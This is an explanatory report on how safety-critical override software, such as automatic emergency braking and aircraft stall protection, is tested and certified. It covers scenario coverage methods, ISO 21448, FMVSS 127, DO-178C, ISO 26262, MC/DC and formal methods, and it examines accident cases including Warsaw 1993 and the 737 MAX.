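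Researchers on automated driving describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car cutting in ahead. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so a tester can run it. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the German PEGASUS project finds a scenario's factors by dividing the surroundings into six layers, from road geometry to weather. It also reports the criticism that methods for choosing values, including grouping and combinatorial testing, offer no systematic way to tell when coverage is meaningful.

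*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a minimum set of scenarios for emergency manoeuvres, with tests at every safety-relevant boundary and combinations of the most influential factors, two or three at a time. It also advises engineers to respect known orderings, such as that a slippery road is at least as demanding as one with good grip. This ordering holds for missed braking, because a car takes longer to stop on ice, but it can reverse for wrongful braking. A car that brakes fully for no reason slows much faster on dry asphalt, which gives a lorry behind it less time to react. An override therefore needs a separate ordering for each of these two kinds of failure.

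### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, appears at least once. Four tests are enough to cover all pairs for three factors with two values each:

| Test | Radar and camera | Driver | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Not braking | Dry |
| 2 | Agree | Braking | Wet |
| 3 | Disagree | Not braking | Wet |
| 4 | Disagree | Braking | Dry |

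These tests would reveal any error that depends on one or two of the factors. They would miss an error that appears only when the sensors disagree, the driver is braking and the road is wet, because no test combines all three.

When each factor has five values, any two factors have 25 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of them. Covering all pairs therefore takes at least 25 tests, and covering all triples takes at least 125. Ten factors need somewhat more, because covering each pair or triple exactly once is possible only with six or fewer factors. The ten factors have 9.8 million possible combinations, but a few dozen tests can still cover every pair.

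The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t factors is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, where v is the number of values per factor and n is the total number of factors. Adding factors therefore adds few tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of 34 factors with two values each, which have 17 billion combinations but need only 33 tests to cover every triple. Adding values increases the number of tests faster, and NIST advises testers to use fewer than about ten per factor. Moving from pairs to triples multiplies the number of tests by about v.

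Covering all pairs gives limited protection against failures that occur only when three factors take particular values. For any three factors with five values each, an array of 40 tests covers at most 40 of the 125 possible combinations. If only one of the 125 triggers a failure, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the array has at least a 68 per cent chance of missing it.

### How many factors interact in real failures

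The value of t depends on how many factors usually have to coincide before software fails. NIST began studying this in 1999 and compiled results for six kinds of system. The table gives the cumulative share of failures that each number of factors could trigger.

| System | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
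| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (TCAS) | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when two factors combined, an altitude adjustment of zero and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute.

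No failure in these studies needed a combination of more than six factors to trigger it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that they cannot guarantee finding every defect. The ten-factor brake would need at least 625 tests to cover all four-way combinations and at least 15,625 to cover all six-way ones, which a simulator could easily run.

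It is doubtful that these figures apply to override software. NIST defines a failure as a result that differs from the specified one, so the data exclude cases where software correctly follows a bad specification. TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, is the system in the table most like an override. It also has the lowest share of failures that pairs could trigger. However, researchers planted the TCAS errors, so its share partly reflects which errors they chose.

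Testers also have to decide which factors and values to include. They must reduce a continuous quantity such as speed to a few values, and a narrow dangerous range can fall between them. An array would have included spikes 1.2 seconds apart only if somebody had listed the interval between spikes as a factor.

NIST suggests that failures involve few factors because most decisions in code do. Of 7,685 branching and looping statements in the software of two aircraft models, 94 per cent depended on one or two variables, although one statement depended on 19. This explanation does not apply to neural networks that recognise obstacles in camera images, because they do not reach their decisions through such statements. *TestifAI* (2026), a study of testing for deep-learning systems, describes combinatorial testing as assuming that only a few factors interact.

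The remaining failures may also become more complex as testing proceeds, since testers tend to find the simple ones first. NIST calls its data inconclusive. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) relies on earlier studies for its statement that failures typically involve one or two factors and generally fewer than six. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) warns that triggering a fault may require a combination of more factors than the covering array tests together, and says testers usually use these arrays to supplement other methods.

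### Searching simulation for failures

A search program concentrates tests where the software seems close to failing, instead of spreading them evenly as a covering array does. It runs a simulated scenario and measures how close the car came to an accident, for example by recording the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle. It then changes the speed, the grip or the timing slightly, keeps the changes that reduced the gap, and repeats. This way it can find a dangerous combination of values that lie between the fixed ones in an array.

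Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) have extended the method to traffic in which several vehicles react to one another. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, they note that common approaches test a single automated vehicle among traffic set up in advance. Their program, EVITA, searches for scenarios that produce many different interactions between automated vehicles while keeping each scenario as simple as possible. Emergency brakes can also interact, for example when one car brakes wrongly and the car behind it has to make an emergency stop.

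Most scenario searches are better suited to finding missed interventions than wrongful ones. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), most research ranks scenarios by how critical they are and concentrates on the highest-ranked. But the worst wrongful interventions happen on a clear road, where the situation becomes critical only when the software brakes. A search for them needs a different measure, such as how hard the car brakes with no obstacle in its path.

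Some teams combine methods. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure in which engineers cover combinations of value ranges, draw random values from within each range, cluster the results and test only the centre of each cluster. This reduces the number of tests but selects the most typical cases, and an override is more likely to fail near the edge of a cluster.

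A search that finds nothing may have stopped too early, used the wrong measure or run in an unrealistic simulator. NHTSA declined to use simulation for compliance tests of emergency braking partly because of concerns about realism. The agency explains in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that it would first have to be sure that simulated scenarios represented the real world and gave the same results as tests of the actual car.

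### Measuring coverage of a known list

Engineers can calculate how much of a list of situations their tests cover. *WM-Cov* (2026), a measure for simulated driving, calculates the share of categories the tests reach in each dimension, such as type of interaction or level of risk, and the share of selected pairs of categories they reach. It includes pairs because driving failures often depend on a combination of context and behaviour. The overall score is a weighted average of the two parts. With equal weights, tests that reach every category but only 40 per cent of the selected pairs score 70 per cent, so a reader needs both parts to interpret the score.

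A set of scenarios can achieve 100 per cent coverage even if the recordings it came from do not capture everything that happens on the road. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) applied its measures to more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from drone recordings of German motorways. The scenarios achieved 100 per cent coverage under certain conditions, but the study left the completeness of the recordings to future research.

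Sorting recorded traffic by hand is slow, so researchers are automating it. *SCOUT* (2025) estimates scenario coverage from data that an automated vehicle's navigation software has already computed. Its developers tested it on 90,000 real driving scenes and trained it on labels from a larger vision-language model, which had been tuned on human annotations. It can therefore reproduce that model's mistakes, and it can assess only the scenes a vehicle has recorded.

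### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can judge what their scenarios are missing with the help of the coupon-collector problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every type of item at least once. Suppose driving encounters fall into 1,000 equally likely classes. Once engineers have seen k classes, the next encounter belongs to a new one with probability (1,000 − k)/1,000. Seeing every class takes an average of 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 7,485 encounters, and the last class alone accounts for 1,000 of these. A team that stops at 7,485 has a 43 per cent chance of missing at least one class. It needs about 9,900 encounters to be 95 per cent confident of having seen them all.

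Scenario classes differ in frequency, and the rarest largely determine how many scenarios a team needs. To be 95 per cent confident of seeing a class with frequency p at least once, a team needs about 3/p draws. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the coupon-collector problem to recordings from the same set of German motorways. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes into classes, and varied the number of classes. They calculated how many scenes a team would need to be 95 per cent confident of seeing every class in the catalogue and one further class of a given frequency.

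| Classes in the catalogue | Further class: 1 in 1,000 | Further class: 1 in 10,000 | Further class: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training data contained 9,841 scenes. For a further class that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenes, this is more than enough with 64 classes but only a third of what is needed with 128. A team could therefore make the same recordings look complete by using broader classes. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of classes. Their figures are approximate, because they ran 100,000 simulations but their formula required trillions. They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, so the class frequencies do not match those on the road.

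Engineers can estimate the probability that the next encounter belongs to an unseen class without knowing how many classes exist. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is N₁/N, where N is the number of encounters so far and N₁ is the number of classes that have appeared exactly once. The reasoning is that an encounter removed from the records would look new compared with the rest only if its class had appeared exactly once.

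Suppose a team has sorted 10,000 encounters, and 40 classes have appeared once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a kind the team has never seen is 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each with 20 encounters a day, would meet about 8,000 unfamiliar ones daily. If another 15 classes have appeared twice, the standard formula gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.24 to 0.56 per cent. The team could keep recording until the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

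Both methods handle rare scenarios poorly. A scenario that occurs once in a million encounters has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the team's 10,000 records, but the fleet would meet it about twice a day. The team can include it in the coupon-collector calculation only if they already suspect that something so rare exists, and they would then need about three million records. The Good-Turing estimate also covers scenarios the team does not suspect, but a single one-in-a-million scenario is far too rare to affect a result of 0.4 per cent.

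The Good-Turing estimate is zero if no class has appeared exactly once, but a class that occurs once in 10,000 encounters still has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from 10,000 records. Both methods assume that future encounters will resemble past ones. A team can learn little about city streets from recordings of German motorways, and a new type of vehicle can create classes that did not exist when the team collected its data.

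The estimates also do not measure harm. The unseen 0.4 per cent could be harmless, or it could include a situation in which the software always brakes wrongly. If the hazard assessment allows one wrongful stop in ten million hours, the unseen scenarios that cause wrongful stops must be extremely rare, and showing this by driving alone would take an impractical number of failure-free hours.

### What ISO 21448 and ISO 34502 require

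ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, divides scenarios into four groups. The table applies them to an emergency brake.

| Group | Example | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | The car ahead slows in daylight and the brake responds correctly | Check that this remains true |
| Known, hazardous | The radar mistakes an overhead sign for a stationary car | Improve or restrict the function, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
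| Unknown, hazardous | The car approaches a stopped lorry at 110 km/h, and nobody has considered this case | Look for such cases through analysis, simulation and driving |
| Unknown, not hazardous | A trailer carries an unusual load, which the brake would handle correctly | Add the case to the known group if it turns up |

A change in the software can move scenarios from one group to another. The rule to ignore stationary objects when the vehicle is travelling above 80 km/h made overhead signs harmless but made stopped lorries hazardous. Developers who retest only the signs will think they have reduced the hazardous group. After each change, developers therefore have to reconsider both wrongful and missed interventions.

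Under ISO 21448, developers set their own acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harmful false braking, and derive a validation target from it, such as a driving distance or a number of test cases. They can stop testing once they have met the target and can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not set a number of scenarios or a universal stopping rule, so two manufacturers can follow it and stop at very different points. An annex to the 2019 trial version includes a worked example for false alarms in emergency braking.

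ISO 34502 (2022) gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate automated driving systems on motorways and similar limited-access roads. Engineers evaluate whether the system avoids reasonably foreseeable accidents that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. They look for critical scenarios in three areas: what the system perceives, what other traffic does and how well the vehicle can be controlled.

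Much of the approach comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Its framework combines three road layouts with two manoeuvres by the automated car and four by other vehicles, which gives 24 types of traffic scenario. Each type still has continuous ranges of speed, distance and timing, so the number of types does not determine the number of tests. Engineers use traffic data to decide which values are reasonably foreseeable, but these data are sparsest for rare events.

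The framework was not written for an emergency brake that assists a human driver, and it does not cover misuse or the human-vehicle interface. Developers of an override can reuse its traffic and sensor scenarios but have to add scenarios in which the driver and the software disagree.

Newer standards in the same series describe how to specify the conditions in which an automated system may operate (ISO 34503, 2023), how to categorise scenarios (ISO 34504, 2024), and how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases (ISO 34505). They make scenario collections easier to compare and share, but none sets a minimum number of scenarios that applies to every system. DO-178C gives a clearer end point for testing airborne software. It requires tests of every requirement and a measure of how much of the code those tests exercise, but neither check reveals a missing scenario.

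### The fixed test list in FMVSS 127

By contrast, FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, gives manufacturers a short list of track tests. Three scenarios involve a vehicle ahead that is stopped, moving more slowly or braking. NHTSA runs these in daylight, both with no braking by the driver and with too little to avoid a crash. Test speeds go up to 80 km/h when the driver doesn't brake and 100 km/h when the driver does. Other tests, some in darkness, use pedestrian mannequins. The car must avoid contact in every test.

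Two further tests check for wrongful braking:

- **Steel plate:** The car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat in its lane. The plate is 2.4 metres by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, like those that cover trenches at roadworks.
- **Pass-through:** The car drives between two stationary test vehicles in the adjacent lanes, which are 4.5 metres apart.

In both tests, the software may not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration to any braking by the driver. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wanted no added braking. NHTSA replied that small decelerations are hard to distinguish from the effects of wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and are unlikely to cause a crash.

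NHTSA says it has only two tests of wrongful braking because it cannot test every circumstance in which wrongful braking might occur. It calls them a baseline that is "by no means comprehensive" and holds manufacturers responsible for preventing false braking in other situations. It chose these tests because steel plates are a known problem for some sensors and city drivers often pass between parked cars. The agency agreed that the curved-road and turning scenarios in UN Regulation 152 were also relevant, but did not add them.

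Some suppliers and manufacturers opposed the two tests, arguing that a developer could program a car to pass specific tests, that current sensors no longer have these weaknesses and that performance in two scenarios is weak evidence of performance in ordinary driving. These are good reasons not to treat a pass as proof of reliability, but they do not justify dropping the tests. As NHTSA pointed out, the tests can stop an old weakness from returning in a new design.

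NHTSA also considered accepting documents in place of the tests. Manufacturers would have kept records showing that they had followed ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or similar standards to prevent false braking. Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict and document every false-positive scenario. NHTSA kept the track tests, although it thought following such standards in good faith would probably make cars safer. It can still request such records in an investigation.

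NHTSA applied similar reasoning to tests for missed braking. It said its scenarios represent the most common types of rear-end crash and that any new one must bring a safety benefit, be achievable for manufacturers, and be practical and safe to run. It also considers whether manufacturers would provide the same performance without a rule. It therefore rejected proposals to test braking for a vehicle ahead in the dark, for a vehicle only partly in line with the test car, and on curved roads. More than 40 per cent of fatal rear-end crashes involving the front of a light vehicle in 2019 happened in the dark, but NHTSA found that the cars it tested performed almost as well in darkness as in daylight. It also expected the pedestrian tests to encourage good performance at night.

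A fixed list lets the regulator be strict about each test. In NHTSA's consumer rating programme, a car passes if it succeeds in at least five of seven runs. Under FMVSS 127 a car has to pass every run, and NHTSA may carry out any number of runs, according to the Federal Register notice of November 2024. A car that avoids the obstacle 90 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding in at least five of seven runs, but only a 48 per cent chance of succeeding in all seven.

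Even a single scenario on a short list is hard to specify correctly. In one pedestrian test, parked vehicles hide the mannequin until it moves out from behind them. NHTSA's first proposal omitted the distance between the mannequin and the farthest parked vehicle. The 2024 rule added it, but the test was then harder than intended for very narrow cars at the edge of the permitted tolerances, so NHTSA corrected it again.

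The list leaves out the disagreement between driver and software that makes emergency braking an override. In both tests for wrongful braking, the test driver releases the accelerator when a warning sounds or when the car is 2.1 seconds from the plate or the parked vehicles, whichever comes first. Manufacturers had argued that automatic braking at high speed could deprive drivers of a safer way to avoid a crash. NHTSA replied that steering works only if an adjacent lane has enough space and the driver can control the car at that speed. It added that the rule does not specify what the software must do when a driver steers to avoid a crash. None of the tests therefore covers a driver who is about to swerve around an obstacle 20 metres away.

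## Verifying the code under DO-178C and ISO 26262

Once a team has its intervention rules and scenarios, it still has to show that the program carries out the rules. DO-178C and ISO 26262 both set out how to do this.

### One rule through DO-178C

Suppose an airliner's stall protection pushes the nose down if the angle of attack is too high or the airspeed is too low, provided the sensor data are marked as valid. Pushing the nose down by mistake near the ground could destroy the aircraft, so the software is level A. The table traces this rule from requirement to test, using illustrative figures.

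| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | If the sensor data are valid, push the nose down when the angle exceeds 14 degrees or the speed falls below 110 knots |
| High-level software requirement | While the data are valid, command the push within 50 milliseconds of either event |
| Low-level software requirement | Every 10 milliseconds, read the three inputs and set "push" to true or false according to the rule |
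| Code | `push := valid and (angle > 14.0 or speed < 110.0);` |
| Test | With valid data at 150 knots, expect no push at 13.9 degrees and a push at 14.1 degrees |

The system requirement comes from engineers working under ARP4754B. High-level requirements describe what the software does as seen from outside. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

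The team must record links between these steps in both directions, as Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar (2023) explain in *Beyond Tradition*. The team can then follow the links downwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and upwards to find code with no corresponding requirement, such as a leftover test routine that can still command a push.

Some software requirements don't trace to a higher-level requirement. The team might decide, for example, that after a restart the push stays off until the sensors have supplied valid data for half a second. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the team must report it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, because the programmers can't judge whether the aircraft can do without stall protection for that long. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructs the reasoning behind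 DO-178C, finds that the claim that the standard delivers safe software depends on this separate assessment.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. They test both ordinary inputs and abnormal ones, such as an angle of 400 degrees. They also run the compiled program instead of relying only on reading the source code, because the compiler can introduce errors.

### What changes between levels

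DO-178C sets out what it requires as objectives, such as showing that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. The table takes its counts of objectives from Ribeiro and colleagues. It takes the number of objectives that need independence and the coverage required at each level from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

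| Level | Objectives | Of these, verification objectives | Objectives that need independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 43 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 41 | 18 | Decision |
| C | 62 | 34 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 9 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means that a person other than the author, or a tool, does the checking. A colleague from the same company can do it.

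The largest step is from D to C. At level D, the team has to show that the high-level requirements are sound and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds checks on the low-level requirements, the software's architecture and the source code.

Level B adds seven objectives. According to Holloway and Graydon, three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three concern whether testers can verify the team's work, and one is decision coverage. Level A adds two more: a stricter coverage criterion and a check on any machine code added by the compiler that can't be traced to the source code. Level A also raises the number of objectives that require independence from 18 to 30.

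Authorities usually review a project at four points: after planning, when the team has written and reviewed at least half the code, when it has done the same for the tests, and at the end. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes how accredited evaluators do this work under an authority's oversight. In the United States, many of these evaluators work for the company whose software they assess. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest, but also gives the argument that insiders know the system better than visiting reviewers and that the arrangement puts more people on the work.

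### Modified condition/decision coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that this is useful even though the tests come from the requirements, because if the tests miss some of the code, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody specified.

The stall rule has three conditions, each true or false, which gives eight combinations. Statement coverage only requires a test to run the line once. Decision coverage requires the result to be true at least once and false at least once, which takes two tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough:

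| Test | Sensor valid | Angle too high | Speed too low | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Push |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No push |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No push |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Push |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the sensor is valid, tests 1 and 3 only in the angle, and tests 3 and 4 only in the speed. The result changes within each pair. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests and usually no more, so one with 20 conditions usually needs 21 tests instead of the 1,048,576 required to cover every combination.

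Four tests can still miss a mistake in the logic. If a programmer writes the rule in C and leaves out the brackets, the compiler reads it as "(valid and angle too high) or speed too low". All four tests pass and the coverage is complete, but the software now pushes the nose down when the speed reading is low and the data are invalid. The line in the table above is in Ada, and Ada compilers reject it without the brackets.

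A programmer could also write "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two conditions is true. That version passes the same four tests, but it doesn't push when the angle is too high and the speed is too low at the same time, which is when a stall is most likely. Running all eight combinations would expose both mistakes. MC/DC is a minimum, and with only three conditions there is little reason not to test every combination.

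Even eight tests cannot show that the rule is right. If ice makes the wing stall at 12 degrees, the test at 13.9 degrees still passes only when the software does not push, because the tester took the 14-degree limit from the requirement. A faulty sensor marked as valid causes the same problem. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the computers accepted the readings from two frozen vanes. A test of that case would set "valid" and "angle too high" to true and would pass if the software commanded the push that made the aircraft descend.

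Rushby identifies two purposes of MC/DC besides thorough testing. Because testers have to exercise every branch of the code with tests drawn from the requirements, the requirements must be about as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also exposes code that no test can reach, which might run in unforeseen circumstances. An applicant who replaced MC/DC with another form of thorough testing could lose both benefits.

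A team that relies on a tool to measure coverage also has to qualify the tool, because a faulty one could report untested code as tested. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) examines what this would take for Rust, a newer programming language, and concludes that using Rust in level A software is feasible after considerable further work. Components that learn their behaviour from data pose a more basic problem. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that testers can't show coverage of requirements that exist only inside a learned model.

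### The same steps under ISO 26262

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. The example is again an emergency brake, whose limiter ends the braking after half a second unless a second sensor confirms the obstacle. The hazard analysis produces the safety goal of avoiding unintended full braking. Engineers turn this goal into requirements for the system and then for the software, design the architecture and its units, and write and test the code.

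The limiter's rule could be "data valid and (obstacle confirmed or braking time under half a second)". It has the same form as the stall rule, so the same pattern of four tests achieves MC/DC. The tests also have the same weakness, because they would pass even if half a second of braking were too long to be safe for the lorry behind.

For each step, Part 6 lists methods and grades how strongly it recommends them at each ASIL. The table shows some of the methods in the 2018 edition for checking individual units of code.

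| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by reviewers | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests based on requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Branch coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
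| Fault injection | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal verification | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |

Under ISO 26262, a team can leave out a highly recommended method if it justifies the methods it uses instead. DO-178C, by contrast, specifies what the team must show and, apart from the coverage criteria, leaves the team largely free to choose its methods.

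Fault injection means corrupting data or hardware signals to see whether the software's defences work. For example, testers could freeze the limiter's timer and check that the brakes still release. This can reveal weaknesses that tests with normal inputs miss, but only for faults the testers have thought of.

#### Splitting a requirement between two elements

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict safety requirement between two independent elements and develop one or both to a lower level. If ordinary quality management counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts must add up to the original level. An ASIL D requirement can therefore become C and A, B and B, or D and quality management. The brake controller and the limiter could both be ASIL B if each could prevent a wrongful full stop by itself. For a catastrophic failure condition in aircraft, ARP4754B similarly allows two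 independent elements to be developed at levels A and C, or both at level B.

The split is valid only if no single cause can defeat both elements, so engineers have to look for shared sensors, processors and power supplies. The two elements can also share a mistaken requirement. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) points out that writing several versions of a program does not help if they all follow the same wrong requirement.

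Ashmore and colleagues also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements. The programs shared more faults than they would have if the faults were independent. Professional teams might do better, but DO-178C notes that developers usually cannot measure how different two versions are, so they normally treat the difference only as additional protection.

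Splitting an override requirement between two elements can also cause more missed interventions. If both elements must agree before the car brakes fully, a fault in either one can block a needed stop.

#### Confirmation reviews

ISO 26262 also requires confirmation reviews, in which people who did not write the main safety documents check them. At ASIL D, the person who makes the overall safety assessment must come from a different department or organisation, one that does not share the developers' management or budget and has no part in the decision to release the product. At ASIL C, the assessor only has to come from another team.

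The hazard analysis needs the most independent kind of review whatever the ASIL. This is sensible because a mistake there can lower the ASIL and so relax all the later checks.

### How the two standards compare

| | DO-178C at level A | ISO 26262 at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Someone other than the author checks the work for 30 of 71 objectives | A person from a separate department or organisation assesses safety, and others review the main documents |
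| Outside approval | An aviation authority or its designee reviews the evidence as part of approving the aircraft | The standard requires none, and the assessor can work for the manufacturer |
| Treatment of the operator | No objective concerns the pilots' behaviour | Drivers' ability to avoid harm helps to set the ASIL, but Part 6 does not re-examine it |

ISO 26262 requires the final assessor to be more independent of the developers than DO-178C does, but the manufacturer can employ both the assessor and the developers, and it decides whether to follow the standard at all. Under DO-178C, an aviation authority can refuse to approve the aircraft.

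Neither standard requires the software team to examine how the operator will respond. Rushby notes that certification does not treat pilots' confusion about what the automation is doing as a software matter, even though poor design choices often cause that confusion. The team also takes as given any assumption about the operator that helped set the software's assurance level, such as Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

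### What formal methods can prove

A mathematical proof can cover every input, not only the ones selected for testing. With a formal method, engineers write a requirement in a precisely defined language and use a program to prove that the code or the design satisfies it. If the proof fails, the program can often supply a counterexample. For the stall rule, engineers could require that the software never pushes when the data are invalid. The version without brackets would fail, with low speed and invalid data as the counterexample.

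DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use proofs to meet some objectives they would otherwise meet through reviews and tests. According to Rushby, its two main conditions are that the mathematical model includes everything the real software can do and that the analysis is sound. A sound analysis may raise false alarms but cannot miss an error of the kind it looks for.

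In 2003, before DO-333 was published, Astrée, an analysis program written by French researchers, examined the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 airliner, which had about 132,000 lines of C. In 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, it proved that the code could not produce a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or computing a number too large to store. An error of the second kind led to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996, when an oversized number shut down the backup navigation unit and, moments later, the identical active unit.

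The A330's filter for false angle readings could have passed the same analysis. On Qantas flight 72, it correctly calculated the average of one true reading and one false one, without dividing by zero or overflowing.

Engineers can also apply formal methods to the requirements. Rushby reports that Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, found it useful to check software requirements against safety properties. In the *DesCert* research project, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) applied a set of formal-methods tools to a drone's fail-safe function, which responds to a low battery, a lost GPS or radio signal, or a breach of the permitted flying area. They wrote the requirements in a restricted language that programs could analyse. The tools checked them for general defects and against specific safety properties, and generated tests from them.

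Checks like these can show that two requirements conflict or that one violates a written safety property, but not that the property itself is right. To prove that 14 degrees is the right limit, engineers would need a mathematical model of the wing, the ice and the pilot, and only measurements could show whether that model was accurate. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter, lists further reasons not to rely on a proof alone. The requirements may omit a critical situation, the design may have changed since the proof, or the compiler may have produced machine code that behaves differently from the source.

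### The claim that certified software has never crashed an airliner

Defenders of DO-178C usually begin with its safety record. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) said of the previous edition that investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software failure, although more than 22,000 certified jets were flying. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) still states that no recorded commercial crash is attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard.

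Whether this is true depends on what counts as a software failure. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an earth bank. Two people died and fire destroyed the aircraft. Its software blocked reverse thrust and the spoilers, the panels that press the aircraft onto the runway, until sensors indicated that it was firmly on the ground. The rule existed because deploying either in flight can cause a crash.

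The crew landed fast on a runway with standing water, and one main wheel touched down well before the other. Kelly, in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, estimates that the aircraft covered nearly a kilometre in 12 seconds before braking began. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but said the design of the braking systems had also limited what the pilots could do. Daniels lists Warsaw as a case in which the software correctly implemented a requirement that was unsafe in unforeseen circumstances.

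The A320 at Warsaw and both 737 MAX aircraft that crashed were total losses in passenger service, so the no-crash claim holds only if it excludes crashes in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement.

The crash of Lion Air flight 610 weakens even this narrower claim. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every 737 MAX when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. In 2019 Boeing acknowledged that the display software did not meet those requirements, because the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors, since it could have helped mechanics find the faulty vane after the previous flight.

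Boeing's statement does not make clear whether the mistake was in the code or in the more detailed requirements the programmers worked from. DO-178C covers both steps, so its checks should have caught the mistake either way. However, the missing alert did not push the nose down, and Boeing maintained that its absence did not affect safety. No published investigation has identified code that failed its requirements as the main cause of an airliner crash.

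The claim also leaves out test flights and near misses. In *A small taste of what we're up against*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2018) recalled having listed 15 incidents involving software, most of them due to requirements, as well as the loss of an A330 on a test flight in 1994. Ashmore and colleagues describe a near miss in Taipei in June 2020, when all three primary flight control computers of an A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, disabling the spoilers, reverse thrust and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without this problem.

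### Whether following the process makes software safe

DO-178C may not be the reason for aviation's good record. Rushby suggests other explanations, such as the thorough investigation of accidents, the industry's slow pace of change and the long experience of the few companies that build these systems. He worries that outsourcing is weakening some of these safeguards. Thomas (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, calls avionics a very special case, because a crash can threaten a manufacturer's existence and companies invest heavily in designs that keep working when a component fails. Carmakers have weaker incentives of this kind, and crash investigators seldom examine a car's code, so aviation's record is weak evidence of how well ISO 26262 works.

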